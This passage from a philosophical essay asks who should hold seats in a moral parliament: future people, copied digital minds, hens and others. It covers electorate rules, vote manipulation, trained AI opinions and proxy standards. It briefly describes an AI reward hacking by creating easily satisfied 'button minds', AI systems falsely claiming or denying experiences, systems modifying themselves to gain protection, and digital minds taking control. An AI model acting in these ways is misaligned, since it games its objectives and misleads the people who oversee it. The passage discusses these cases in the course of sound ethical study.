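The non-identity problem has limits. Tännsjö accepts, from an example based on Alan Carter's work, that someone who hides a can of poisoned food harms the stranger who eats it generations later, since hiding a can need not change who is born. He is less convincing about miserable lives. If a government creates people whose lives are worse than nothing, he expects them to protest, but he still finds it hard to say that the decision affected them. Many philosophers hold an asymmetric view. As Shulman and Bostrom describe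 it, there are strong reasons not to create beings with terrible lives, though there may be no duty to create happy ones. A parliament could adopt this view by giving possible beings proxies who may vote only against lives not worth living. Those proxies would block the 50 miserable minds without anyone having to decide whether the minds were "really" going to exist, but they would do nothing for Rosa or Idris.

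### Four lists

Apart from such proxies, a designer can choose between four rules for who goes on the list. Every being on the list gets one seat. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to create 900 digital minds. Ten babies are already on the way, and another 40 children will be born later. Which children those 40 are depends on the decision. For simplicity, assume nobody dies.

| List | Who has a seat in the vote | Share held by the 100 people |
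|---|---|---|
| Present | Those who exist now | 100% |
| Certain | Those who will exist whatever the parliament chooses | 91% |
| Forecast | Everyone expected to exist after the action | 10% if it creates the minds, 67% if it does not |
| Growing | Those who exist now, plus each newcomer on arrival | 100% now, 10% once everyone has arrived |

The present list gives future people only indirect representation. The certain list barely improves on it, since hardly anyone beyond the next few years is certain to exist. It fits a strict "person-affecting" view of ethics, in which morality is about, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's words, "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom point out that this strict view gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and that most people would reject it for that reason. Milder versions give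 existing people some extra weight.

The forecast list has the opposite problem. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite a conservative estimate of 10,000 expected future people for every person alive. At that ratio, the 100 people would share the parliament with a million future people and hold about 0.01% of the seats. That might be fair, but the estimate depends on decisions the parliament has yet to make, such as whether to risk human extinction.

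Moret has a different objection to the forecast list. An AI that acts on the extrapolated wishes of everyone it expects to exist after its action could score well by creating minds that are easy to satisfy. For example, it might be able to fulfil 80% of what the 100 people want. It could instead create a million of the minds that want only to have a red button pressed once, and then press the button. Running these minds uses resources, so the people get only 10% of what they want. Average fulfilment still rises from 80% to almost 100%, and the total rises far more. Moret calls this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The button minds need not be super-beneficiaries, since each can gain very little as long as there are enough of them.

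Moret therefore defends the growing list. At each moment the AI acts on the extrapolated wishes of all existing sentient beings. If its action brings new beings into existence, it adds them to the list and then decides again. The 100 people would now decide whether to create the button minds, and they would refuse because they would know that the newcomers would join the list and take over. Any newcomers the members do choose to create get direct standing from their first moment, and Moret thinks this protects them. Even if the members wanted to spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering, the victims would be on the list as soon as they existed, and their wishes would be so strongly opposed to the suffering that the AI would "almost certainly" stop it.

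The argument works against an AI that picks its own electorate, but it is weaker against members who want new allies. If 51 of the 100 people vote to create 900 minds that share their views, their side goes from 51% of the seats to 95%. The members' foresight protects them from the button minds, but here it gives them a reason to create new minds. Moret might answer that extrapolated people would be too wise or too decent to do this. That may be true, but Moret refused to trust extrapolation in the same way when the list contained only humans.

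Members may also try to keep newcomers off the list. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median forecast that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist. They expected 50% to support basic protection from harm and only 30% to support any civil rights beyond that. If those forecasts are about right, members of a parliament with a growing list would have to adopt a rule beforehand that adds newcomers automatically and is hard to repeal.

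### Arriving after the division

Joining the list on arrival does little for newcomers if nothing remains to decide. Suppose the 100 people control 1,000 units of land, energy and computing power, and divide them permanently, ten units each. The 900 digital minds arrive the following year and get 90% of the seats in the parliament, but no resources remain to allocate. If the members had waited and then divided everything equally, the digital minds would have had 900 units.

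Moret could reply that the AI would divide everything again, because it serves whoever exists at the time. This is a good reply if the division is only a rule that the AI can change, but it fails if the members have already burned the fuel or made the rule impossible to change. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect that advanced AI could enforce treaties and constitutions permanently, using exact copies of minds committed to upholding them. They mention minority rights and tyranny as possible uses.

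The same limit applies to Moret's claim about suffering. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft could, over a very long time, evolve into animals that suffer. If their planet is 100 light years away, help cannot reach them until at least 200 years after their first sign of distress. Even a short delay can matter for a digital mind. If it runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, it experiences one day in a terrible state as nearly three years. The growing list protects only beings whom the AI can notice and reach in time, which is a smaller group than Moret suggests.

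Bruce Ackerman's theory of justice has a similar gap. It says that citizens must be able to justify their share of resources to anyone who can challenge it, including the next generation once its members become citizens. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, point out that people further in the future cannot challenge those who used up their resources, because they will never meet them. In their example, each person alive today started with one grain of an all-purpose resource, and together they leave 100,000 grains to a generation of 75,000. Those people use one grain each and can grow only 25,000 more, which leaves 50,000 grains for the next 75,000 people, or two thirds of a grain each.

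Letting the middle generation complain that it cannot both use its own grains and leave enough for its successors could repair Ackerman's theory. But the later generation would then get protection only because its troubles create a problem for the middle generation, which is indirect representation again. Arrhenius and Andersson find this unsatisfying. Most people would give the same reason for thinking it wrong to plant a bomb that kills several children in a park, whether it explodes now or several generations later. Under the growing list, today's children could vote against the first bomb, but the later children would join the list only after the second had been planted.

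The obvious amendment is to restrict irreversible choices. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. In the example, the 100 people might divide only 500 units and hold the other 500 for newcomers. Choosing the size of the reserve still requires a forecast of how many will come, but relying on this forecast is much safer than using the forecast list, provided the reserve is fixed. If it grew with every newcomer, people could enlarge it by creating more minds. A growing list with a fixed reserve looks like the best of these options, though the present members would choose the reserve's size and have a reason to make it small.

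### One mind and its 900 copies

Software can be copied in an afternoon, so the number of digital minds can grow much faster than the number of future people. One digital mind among 100 people has 1 of 101 seats, or about 1%. If its owner copies it until there are 900, the copies have 900 of 1,000 seats, or 90%. Bacteria could outvote humans too, but Baum notes that only AI could combine such numbers with minds as sophisticated as a human's. He sees a dilemma between disenfranchising the AIs and disenfranchising everyone else. He says that excluding a group because it would win resembles what South Africa's white minority did under apartheid.

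The number of digital minds could become large soon after the first one exists. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* reports a forecast from the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey, who assumed that the first computer system capable of experience would use machine learning and arrive by 2040. Their answers suggest that within five to ten years of that date, such systems would together have a greater capacity for welfare than humanity.

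The simplest defence is to make copies divide the original's share. The 900 copies then hold 1% of the votes between them, as would any other number of copies, so nobody gains votes by copying. But suppose the copies are certainly sentient and have a human welfare range, and the vote is on whether to make them work in a distressing state. The work would lower each copy's welfare by half of that range and raise the welfare of each of the 100 people by 2% of theirs.

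| | People's weight | Copies' weight | Copies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts | 2 | 450 | More than 99% |
| Copies divide one share | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |

Dividing the share among the copies counts 900 possible sufferers as one. Bostrom and Shulman hold instead that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, other things equal. If they are right, the copies' interests should count in full.

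It makes sense for copies of one mind to split a single share of the seats for moral opinions, while each keeps a full share of the seats for interests. If 900 people independently conclude that a theory is right, their agreement is some evidence for it, but 900 copies who agree have mostly repeated a single piece of reasoning. This rule would be harder to apply after a few years, when the copies had lived through different things and begun to disagree, because they would then be more like identical twins, who each get a vote.

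Even if the parliament counts interests in full, people still have a motive to copy minds. Someone who wants cheap electricity could create 900 minds that depend on it, and the parliament would have to take their needs seriously.

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same restriction on humans with the same abilities. They think societies would soon regulate reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, or apply for one of a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the constitution might require them to share their voting power with their duplicates.

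Having to share a vote with the minds one creates would deter an ordinary voter, because a person who created 900 minds would be left with 1/901 of a vote. It would not deter a company, which has no vote to share, so a bond or a quota seems more useful there. In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They also suggest that the law could limit the political power of illegally made copies. This would disadvantage copies who broke no law, but Bostrom and Shulman reply that two beings can have the same moral status without having the same political rights.

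Some protections need no votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers rights for digital people to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. It also considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would stop an owner from reloading a saved copy of a mind that had objected to being reloaded. It proposes minimum standards for the kinds of minds that anyone may create. But it does not recommend granting as many rights as possible, because some rights would give digital people legitimate power and so make it easier for them to take control.

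### Changing the electorate to change the result

Copying is one of many ways to change a vote by changing who takes part in it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys such methods. The first and most brutal is killing the people who disagree, which can get a group its way if an AI follows the combined values of everyone alive. In the population of 100 that gave 17 seats to the view that counts animals, killing the ten enthusiasts would cut that view's share to 10%.

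Baum imagines a country that spends its money on AI research while a rival spends on weapons. The first country builds an advanced AI and, for ethical reasons, has it follow the values of all living humans. The rival then kills everyone in the first country, and the AI adopts the rival's values. Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder makes this unlikely in most cases, but he fears that a very powerful AI might tempt a state to try it, and that the state might miscalculate and destroy itself too.

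Past killings bias the count in the same way. According to Baum, Indigenous peoples tend to give more moral weight to nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. Without genocide they would be a much larger part of humanity, so an average of today's moral views probably gives both less weight than it otherwise would. He argues that a procedure which ignores this history in effect accepts that might makes right. Governments have also changed the makeup of their populations through policies ranging from encouraging births in one group to forced sterilisation in another.

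Interest weighting is open to manipulation too. An opponent of the animals' seats could cull animals to reduce their share. Baum argues more generally that people could manipulate an AI that maximises the quality of experience by changing how much the beings around it can experience. The beings might even do this themselves. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* suggests that if society protected AI systems that showed enough signs of moral patienthood, a borderline system would have a reason to modify itself to show more of them. With a threshold of 5%, a system with a 4% probability of sentience would need to change only slightly.

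Freezing the list at a date before anyone had a motive to change it would stop most of these tricks, but it would bring back the present list and its faults. A designer could instead keep the seats of people whom others killed in order to change the vote, and fill them according to the views those people had held. This rule requires a judgement about which changes to a population are wrong, and Baum shows that such a judgement cannot be derived from the procedure. If standing belongs to all living adults, the dead are no longer counted, and the count still looks proper. Condemning the killing requires a law or an ethical theory from outside the count. He suggests a hybrid, in which an AI mainly maximises the total welfare that beings experience and consults society's values wherever this would not significantly reduce that total. That would make killing one's opponents less rewarding, but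 it would settle in advance much of what a moral parliament is supposed to leave open.

### Views that somebody designed

A digital mind that can state its moral views could enter its credences in the averaging formula, but somebody else may have chosen those credences. Suppose the view that counts animals has a 17% share in a population of 100, and a company adds 900 minds trained to give that view no credence. The view's share falls to 1.7%. If campaigners for animals had instead trained the 900 to give it a credence of 0.8, its share would be 74%. In both cases, whoever set the training targets has decided most of the outcome. If the 900 minds together had the weight of one individual, the view's share would be 17% or 18%, whoever had trained them.

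Shulman and Bostrom consider designing minds in this way for the sake of peace. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. The split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything by a total utilitarian's standards. It may also be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything by ordinary human standards, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The difficulty is preventing the super-beneficiaries from later taking the humans' share. One of their suggestions is to ensure that a large majority of the digital minds created want to keep the arrangement and will design their successors to want it too.

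Shulman and Bostrom ask whether designing a digital mind's convictions would wrong it. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's convictions before birth, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. A programmer has no natural default to leave alone and must build the mind in one way or another. And an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the implanted ones, whereas a designer could perhaps give a digital mind wishes that fit together. These differences are reasonable grounds for thinking it permissible to create such minds, but not for counting their opinions as independent. Parents also shape their children's views, but they have few children, who often come to disagree with them. A developer can train millions of minds to hold the same view. If the parliament counts all of them, it counts the developer's view once through its staff, who vote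 like everyone else, and again through each mind it has trained.

Training can also remove views. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind resembles that of an ordinary adult human. To avoid angering users, her maker does not let her develop or express political views. Emma seems to have the same interest in taking part in politics as anyone else in her position, but a survey would have no political views to record for her. The averaging formula would therefore treat her like the pig, even though her lack of views results from a business decision.

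A digital mind could sincerely hold a view that somebody designed, so whether it means what it says is a separate question. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the experts' median estimate was that 11.5% of digital minds would systematically deny having experiences that they did have, and the mean was 23%. If seats depended on what minds said about their experiences, about 100 or 200 out of 900 minds would miss out on a seat because of these false denials. These are forecasts made in 2025 about minds that may exist later, not measurements of today's AI systems. They also concern statements about experience, which may be more or less reliable than statements about ethics.

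AI systems could also falsely claim to be moral patients. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* argues that an AI system that can convince people it deserves moral consideration will more easily persuade them of other things, including political views. Companies that train systems to be persuasive might therefore end up with systems that claim to be moral patients, whether or not they are. The parliament may learn little from a system's claim or denial beyond what its developer rewarded.

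A designer could at least test whether a system's answers are stable by rewording the same moral question or asking it again after a long argument. If the system's credence in a theory jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 when the wording changes, it is unclear what number to enter. Passing the test would prove less than failing it, because thorough training also produces stable answers, and Emma's silence, for example, would be perfectly stable. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier version of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. This might catch tampering, though a designer also shaped the earlier version. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that attackers could experiment on one copy until they found a weakness and then use it on all the others. Baum thinks that if digital minds prove vulnerable enough to such attacks, that might be a reason to deny them standing altogether.

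Denying standing to a mind because an attacker has manipulated its opinions would go too far if standing includes having one's interests counted, because the mind can still suffer. Bostrom and Shulman say that people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if the minds would approve of having been created, since a designer could have engineered the approval. By the same reasoning, when a moral parliament assigns seats, it should judge a mind's interests by its misery, even if someone trained the mind to welcome it.

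When counting opinions, the parliament could group together all the minds that one developer trained in the same way and treat each group as a single member. The developer might respond by training 50 slightly different lines, just as splitting 900 animals into two breeds gained them seats under square-root weights. Somebody would then have to judge how independent the lines were. Some digital minds might also reach conclusions by reasoning that their makers dislike and had tried to train out of them. Those opinions are the least likely to simply repeat the developer's own, yet a rule that gave each developer's minds one share between them would give those opinions almost no weight.

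## Who speaks for a being without moral views, and by what standard

If hens, future people and digital minds have seats, somebody has to cast their votes for them. A delegate in Kira's parliament represents an ethical theory, which covers everyone a decision affects, but a hen's proxy represents a single hen and has no moral views of hers to consult.

### A delegate for a theory and a proxy for a hen

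Suppose a motion would move money from bedding for 100 hens to cleaner water for 300 carp, and the carp would gain more than the hens would lose. A delegate for Animal Welfare supports the motion because that theory counts the welfare of both groups. The hens' proxies oppose it and the carp's proxies support it. If votes are proportional to stakes, the carp's proxies outvote the hens' proxies and the motion passes, as the theory recommends.

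The results differ if the carp have no seats. The Animal Welfare delegate would still count them, but the hens' proxies would argue only for the hens, as a lawyer argues only for a client. Leaving a being off the list therefore does more damage in an assembly of proxies than in an assembly of theories. A proxy may also defend conduct that a theory's delegate would oppose. If a strong hen lives better by driving weaker hens from the feeder, her proxy has a reason to vote against separating the hens, and only the weaker hens' proxies will argue for it.

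In what Baum calls measurement by proxy, the proxy instead supplies the missing opinions, like a trusted associate voting for somebody who cannot attend. The proxy's answers could go into the averaging formula as credences.

That model suits future people, who will have moral views even though they cannot attend, but not a hen, who has none. A proxy who assigned her a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism would be making the number up. Any seats she gets would have to represent her interests instead.

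### Instructions, choices, interests and idealised wishes

A proxy can follow instructions, or try to choose what the being would have chosen, which lawyers and doctors call substituted judgement. A proxy can also ignore the being's choices and do what is best for it, which is called the best interests standard. Or it can follow the being's extrapolated volition, meaning what the being would want if it knew more and thought faster, as Yudkowsky proposed an AI should do for humans. These standards give different guidance for a hen, for Rosa, who is born in 2200, and for Emma, a digital mind whose maker keeps her from having political views.

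| | Hen | Rosa | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | None until long after the vote | Available, but her maker trained her |
| Substituted judgement | Her choices between familiar things | A forecast of her tastes | What she would say without her training |
| Best interests | Comfort, health and perhaps a natural life | Water, health and freedom to run her own life | Unclear, since nobody knows whether deletion harms her |
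| Extrapolated volition | The wishes of a far cleverer hen | The wishes of a better-informed Rosa | Her conclusions after long thought, from a start her maker chose |

Substituted judgement works for the hen when she has experience of the options, but best interests is the better standard for vaccines and other things outside her experience. She picks straw over wire when given both, but she would also run from a needle, so a proxy who followed her choices would vote against vaccinating her. An animal's choices also suit the surroundings its species evolved in, so a fish that does well in a river may leap out of a tank and die. Baum points out that cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires, and that interpreting their behaviour or brain scans takes sweeping assumptions about what it is like to be them.

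Emma has the opposite problem. She can answer any question, but somebody has shaped her answers. Baum suggests that people might infer an AI's ethical views from its source code, perhaps with another AI's help. That could reveal views Emma does not express, but not what she would think if her maker had trained her differently, because no untrained version of her exists to examine.

Still, a proxy who overruled Emma whenever her opinions looked manufactured would treat a mind with an adult's abilities like a child. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want people who can represent themselves to do so, and the same rule would give Emma her own vote on most matters. A proxy could step in only where her instructions would leave her in severe distress.

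### Rosa's opinions and Rosa's water

Rosa's proxy could forecast her moral views. Suppose the parliament seats 100 people from the year 2200 alongside the 100 alive now, whose average credence in the view that counts animals is 0.17. If the proxies forecast an average credence of 0.5 in 2200, that view gets 33.5% of the seats. If they forecast 0.05, it gets 11%. Nobody can check the forecast in time, and proxies who care about animals will probably find the higher forecast more believable.

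Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, doubt that predictions of this kind can support representation. Circumstances shape what people want, so people who grow up in cities may not value wilderness. Future people will also disagree with each other, as people do now. Even accurate predictions would leave a worse problem, because today's parliament can shape the preferences being predicted. If it cuts down the forests, the people of 2200 may not miss them, and a proxy who went by their predicted preferences would have no grounds to object.

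Beyleveld and colleagues would instead protect what the philosopher Alan Gewirth called the generic conditions of agency, the things anyone needs to pursue a purpose at all, or to have a fair chance of achieving it. Their examples include life, health, food, shelter, freedom of action, accurate information and further education. A proxy can know that Rosa will need water without knowing whether she will be a farmer or a monk. They add that protecting people's rights and promoting their particular preferences are different aims that call for different institutions.

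A proxy with this job can also avoid the non-identity problem, which might lead Rosa's guardian angel to vote for pumping the wells dry. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argues that future people's claims depend on their coming to exist, and that they have no interest in coming to exist. It matters that somebody will live here in five centuries and want fertile soil and fresh air, whoever that turns out to be. A proxy for whoever lives in Rosa's region in 2200 would vote for rationing.

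This is a better role for a proxy than the guardian angel's, but it changes what representation means, because the proxy now speaks for a position that either Rosa or Idris might fill rather than for either of them. Feinberg also thinks that if all living humans freely agreed to have no more children, the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights. Many advocates of future generations would hate this conclusion, but his proxies would have no grounds to object to the agreement. He does allow that in very special conditions there can be a right not to be born, which fits the proxies who may vote only against lives not worth living.

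Gewirth's conditions support rights only for agents, meaning beings that act for purposes they have chosen and regard as reasons. Rosa qualifies and Emma probably does, but the hen's proxy needs some other basis.

### The hen as a client

Some philosophers have denied that a hen can have a representative. Feinberg replies by distinguishing two kinds of agent. A "mouthpiece" only passes on the client's instructions, so a hen cannot use one. A lawyer or trustee exercises professional judgement and needs very little from the client. Human clients normally hire their agents, give them new directions and dismiss them, which no animal can do. But courts impose lawyers on defendants who don't want them, and trustees act for small children. Feinberg concludes that representing a client without the client's consent may be unwise but is not a contradiction.

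In his view, a client must have interests, which are built out of desires and aims and so require at least rudimentary beliefs. Someone who manages money left to a dog is a representative, because the dog has appetites and purposes of its own, while someone who looks after the Taj Mahal is only a custodian, because nothing is good or bad for the building itself. Plants have no interests by this standard. Gardeners say a bush is flourishing even when they have stopped it from producing seed by pinching off its dead flowers. Species have no interests either, although individual elephants do. A wetland could therefore have a custodian in the parliament but not a proxy.

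John Rawls proposed finding fair principles by asking what people would agree to in an "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides from them who they are. Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, sees no reason in principle why the original position could not include representatives of all sentient beings, with the veil also hiding everyone's species.

Barry does not think it helps to imagine being an animal. Saying "if I were a bear, I would suffer from being baited" adds nothing to the fact that bears suffer from it, and raises a needless puzzle about how a person could be a bear. A proxy for hens should therefore study them rather than picture herself in a cage. Barry also agrees with Peter Singer that rough comparisons are enough to condemn much of what people do to animals, since the animals often lose far more than people gain.

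Peter Carruthers defends contractualism, the theory that morality consists of the rules rational agents would agree on. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, he rejects including representatives for animals among those agents. He objects that the representatives, having no moral beliefs yet, would see no reason to accept less than equal rights for animals, which is far more than common sense allows. He also sees no reason to refuse representatives to microbes, mountains and ancient buildings if animals can have them. His main objection is that the change is arbitrary and explains nothing, because morality would become the set of rules chosen by rational agents who already believed that animals matter.

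Feinberg's test excludes mountains and buildings. Humphreys offers Carruthers a looser test, from the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster, on which only living things have interests. It would exclude stones but not trees. The complaint about equal rights is weaker in a moral parliament than in Rawls's meeting, because the hens' proxies may lose to delegates who disagree with them.

The charge of circularity is a good objection to using an imaginary agreement to explain what morality is. A moral parliament has a more modest purpose. It is a procedure for people who suspect that hens matter but are not sure, so their suspicion can be the reason for appointing a proxy. But Carruthers is right that the reason has to come from outside the procedure, and Baum says the same about every decision on standing.

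T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism replaces the veil of ignorance with a test of justification: an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. According to Elmore, Scanlon allows that trustees could reject principles on animals' behalf but does not adopt the idea, preferring to explain people's treatment of animals by a broader sense in which pain is morally bad. The trustee would still be a useful model, because a trustee who rejects a principle has to give a reason. A hen's trustee could not just say that the hen dislikes cages, but would have to show what a cage does to her and why that is worse than more expensive eggs.

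DeGrazia (2009), in *Just(ice) in Time for Future Generations*, welcomes Scanlon's suggestion but sees a dilemma in it. If the imagined agents would not accept principles that protect animals for their own sake, the theory can't explain why kicking a stray cat for fun wrongs the cat. If they would accept them, that must be because it is unreasonable to deny that animals matter, and then the duty not to harm animals seems more basic than any agreement. DeGrazia and Carruthers draw opposite conclusions about animals, but both imply that agreeing to appoint a trustee cannot make the hen matter.

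### A cleverer hen

Moret wants an AI to go beyond animals' best interests and extrapolate their volitions too. The AI would do this using a detailed model of each animal's mind, without changing the animal. Moret admits that an extrapolated squirrel might have weird preferences and that nobody now has any idea what they would be. But humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so Moret sees no reason to treat the squirrel's limitations as a special obstacle.

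One objection is that coherent extrapolated volition does not apply to animals. Yudkowsky's definition requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. One person might trust the conclusions she would reach after years of arguing with friends, while another might trust those he would reach alone. A hen has no wishes about how she should be extrapolated, so the designer has to make every choice about which improvements to make.

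Those choices can matter a great deal. Baum notes that groups can fall into groupthink, and that solitary philosophers have done much of the best work in ethics. More thought can also lead to conclusions that other people would not welcome. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who presumably did not start out believing that people should stop having children but reasoned his way to that view.

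Moret could drop the troublesome condition, since it still makes sense to ask what a hen would want if she knew more. If the AI changes the model of the hen just enough for it to understand what a vaccine does, the modelled hen wants the vaccine, which a proxy following the hen's best interests would have chosen anyway. If the AI changes the model so much that the modelled hen can read Benatar, it is unclear why her wishes should count as the real hen's.

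Moret discusses identity in response to a different worry, that radical enhancement would in effect replace the beings it was meant to improve. Moret says that, on one account of identity, a being survives enhancement if the changes are gradual and it keeps its old abilities, its memories and many of its basic desires. These conditions are meant for changes to real animals, but they are also a fair test of whether a model still represents the hen. A model that goes straight from a hen's mind to a superhuman one would have trouble meeting them.

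For a hen, then, extrapolation looks either unnecessary or untrustworthy. A proxy can know that she would want unbearable pain to stop without imagining what she would want if she were more intelligent. Extrapolation makes more sense for Rosa and Emma, who can reflect on their wishes and might care how someone else interprets them.

### Nobody to hire or dismiss the proxy

A hen cannot remove a representative who fails her, as voters can, and a person born in the distant future can complain only when her proxy is long dead. Some critics infer that nobody can represent future people. Others think future people don't need representation, because people care about their grandchildren and later generations will be richer. Thompson (2010) replies in *Representing Future Generations* that ties to descendants weaken over generations, and that wealth is poor compensation for irreversible damage.

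Thompson is just as critical of schemes in which living people vote on behalf of future people. Andrew Dobson proposed that members of environmental groups elect special representatives for the future. Thompson objects that this would give some citizens two votes and others one, and that environmental groups disagree among themselves. Kristian Ekeli would give every citizen a second vote, for representatives who could delay legislation. The government would then have to decide which parties were sincerely devoted to the future. In both schemes living voters would elect the representatives, so future people would again be represented only indirectly.

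Thompson would build the representative's duties into the role itself instead of relying on accountability to voters. He cites research suggesting that a role can change the attitudes of the person who fills it. His historical model is the tribune of the plebs in the Roman Republic, who defended the common people, could veto legislation, and answered to nobody while in office. Thompson grants that the comparison is inexact. It is weakest on accountability, because the plebeians elected their tribunes and could tell them what was wrong, which future people cannot do.

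He also limits the trustees' job to protecting the democratic process rather than the whole of future people's welfare. Each generation should leave its successors at least as much capacity to govern themselves as it has. A trustee can pursue this without predicting anyone's tastes or knowing who will be born. In a moral parliament, such a trustee would resist motions that later members could not reverse, so that Rosa could eventually act on her own credences.

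A smaller job is easier to do well, but it leaves much unprotected. A region can run out of groundwater and remain democratic, so Thompson's trustee might let the pumping continue where a trustee for the generic conditions of agency would oppose it. Emma would benefit if she counted as a future citizen. The hen would get nothing, because she will never take part in a democracy.

Hens can't vote on their proxy, but evidence can partly check its claims. If the proxy says that hens want perches, anyone can install some and see whether the hens use them. Nobody can test the claims of Rosa's proxy this way within a lifetime. Emma can contradict her proxy, though her maker may have influenced what she says.

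Someone must still act when a proxy turns out to be wrong, and only voting members can do so. In the population of 100, most of them like cheap eggs, so they could dismiss the hens' proxy for being too effective as well as for incompetence. A fixed term that nobody can renew or cut short would reduce that danger, but it would also keep a bad proxy in place until the term ends.

### The trustee's own theory of welfare

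Even a careful and honest trustee has to decide what counts as a good life for a hen. Suppose she could live in a bare wire cage, a furnished cage with a perch and a nest box, or a free range where she has grass but faces foxes and more disease. One theory judges her life by its pleasures and pains, and another by how far she can live as hens naturally do. The scores here are invented.

| | Pleasure and pain | Natural life |
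|---|---|---|
| Bare cage | 1 | 0 |
| Furnished cage | 5 | 1 |
| Free range | 3 | 9 |

If p is the trustee's credence in the first theory and 1 − p is the credence in the second, the furnished cage has an expected score of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and the free range has 3p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 6p. The two are equal when p is 0.8. Given the same hen and the same facts about her, a trustee who is 90% confident that only feelings matter votes for the furnished cage, and one who is 70% confident votes for the free range.

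The calculation also needs a common scale for the two theories, as Kira does when she maximises expected choiceworthiness. The trustee could avoid needing one by holding a small parliament on theories of welfare, but somebody's credences would have to determine the seats in that parliament too.

So moral opinion still affects the hen's seats, although interest weighting had seemed to remove it. But its role is smaller, because people's views now determine only what is considered good for the hen, whereas under opinion weighting they determine whether she counts at all. A trustee who cares nothing for hens can still judge honestly what is good for her. In this example, no credence would lead a trustee to vote for the bare cage, since it comes last on both theories.

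That suggests a rule under which trustees vote only when every plausible theory of welfare gives the same answer, and otherwise abstain. The hens' trustee would oppose the bare cage and abstain on the choice between the other two. The rule is modest but would still prevent the worst treatment. One drawback is that people who sell furnished cages will still make their case when the trustee abstains. Somebody also has to decide which theories are plausible, and a single eccentric theory on that list could keep the trustee from ever voting.

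### Lots, experts, campaigners and markets

Baum observes that relying on proxies raises the original questions about standing and measurement in a more familiar form, because the designer has to ask who should serve as a proxy and how to measure that person's judgement. The designer can at least interview the proxies.

Thompson compares commissions of experts with assemblies of citizens picked more or less at random. He thinks assemblies have more legitimacy, and that their members can learn the technical side of a subject. Experts on a commission would be "doubly deprived of democratic legitimacy", since they would neither answer to future citizens nor resemble them, while ordinary citizens at least resemble them.

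This argument for choosing by lot holds for Rosa but not for the hen, because no citizen resembles her. Her panel would also share the population's general lack of interest in her. If 12 people are drawn from the population of 100, there is about a one in four chance that the panel will include none of the ten enthusiasts for animals. That matters less if Thompson is right that a role can change how its holder thinks, but an indifferent panel might still put in little effort.

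Experts on hens know more than most people about disease and behaviour, though an industry that pays for their research may influence them. They have no special authority to decide whether a natural life matters apart from how it feels. It would be sensible for experts to report what each farming system does to hens, and for a panel chosen by lot to weigh the theories of welfare. This would keep experts from presenting a moral choice as a technical one.

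Campaign groups have motivation that a random panel may lack, but they may not want what is good for the individual animal. A group devoted to saving a rare breed might support keeping its animals in poor conditions for the sake of the breed, which on Feinberg's account has no interests. Campaigners would be more useful arguing before a panel than sitting on it, because the panel could then hear from groups that disagree.

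A prediction market could take over part of the forecasting. Traders would buy contracts that pay according to some measure of hens' welfare in 2045. One set would be refunded unless the parliament banned cages, and the other would be refunded if it did. If the first traded at 62 and the second at 48, this would suggest that traders expect hens to live better under a ban. The market rewards accurate forecasts whether or not the traders care about hens. But the price gap might have other causes, since a parliament that bans cages may also spend more on vets.

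The market also needs a measure of the hens' welfare, and choosing one again means choosing between theories of welfare. The contracts could instead pay out based on how well people in 2045 believe the hens have fared. The hens' treatment would then depend on human opinion again, though the opinion would be about how well they live rather than whether they matter.

The natural measure for Rosa would be a survey in 2200 asking whether the pumping was a mistake, but few traders will wait that long to be paid. The measure for Emma could be manipulated, because her maker could buy contracts on the welfare of digital minds and then train her successors to report that they are content.

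## What a represented being can win in bargaining

Even a proxy who knows exactly what a hen needs has to bargain for it with delegates who want other things. The result depends on how many seats the hens have and on what happens to them if the delegates fail to agree.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out which deal ideally rational bargainers would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a weighted version of his solution to ethical theories. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. The solution is the deal with the highest score, calculated by raising each side's gain over its disagreement point to the power of that side's weight and multiplying the results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a person's credences as the weights, but a parliament could use shares of the seats.

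### From 20 units to minus eight

Suppose that delegates for people have a weight of 0.8 and the animals' proxies have 0.2. They have 100 units of welfare to divide, and whenever one side gives up a unit the other gains one. A welfare of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. The score of a deal is

(people's gain)^0.8 × (animals' gain)^0.2

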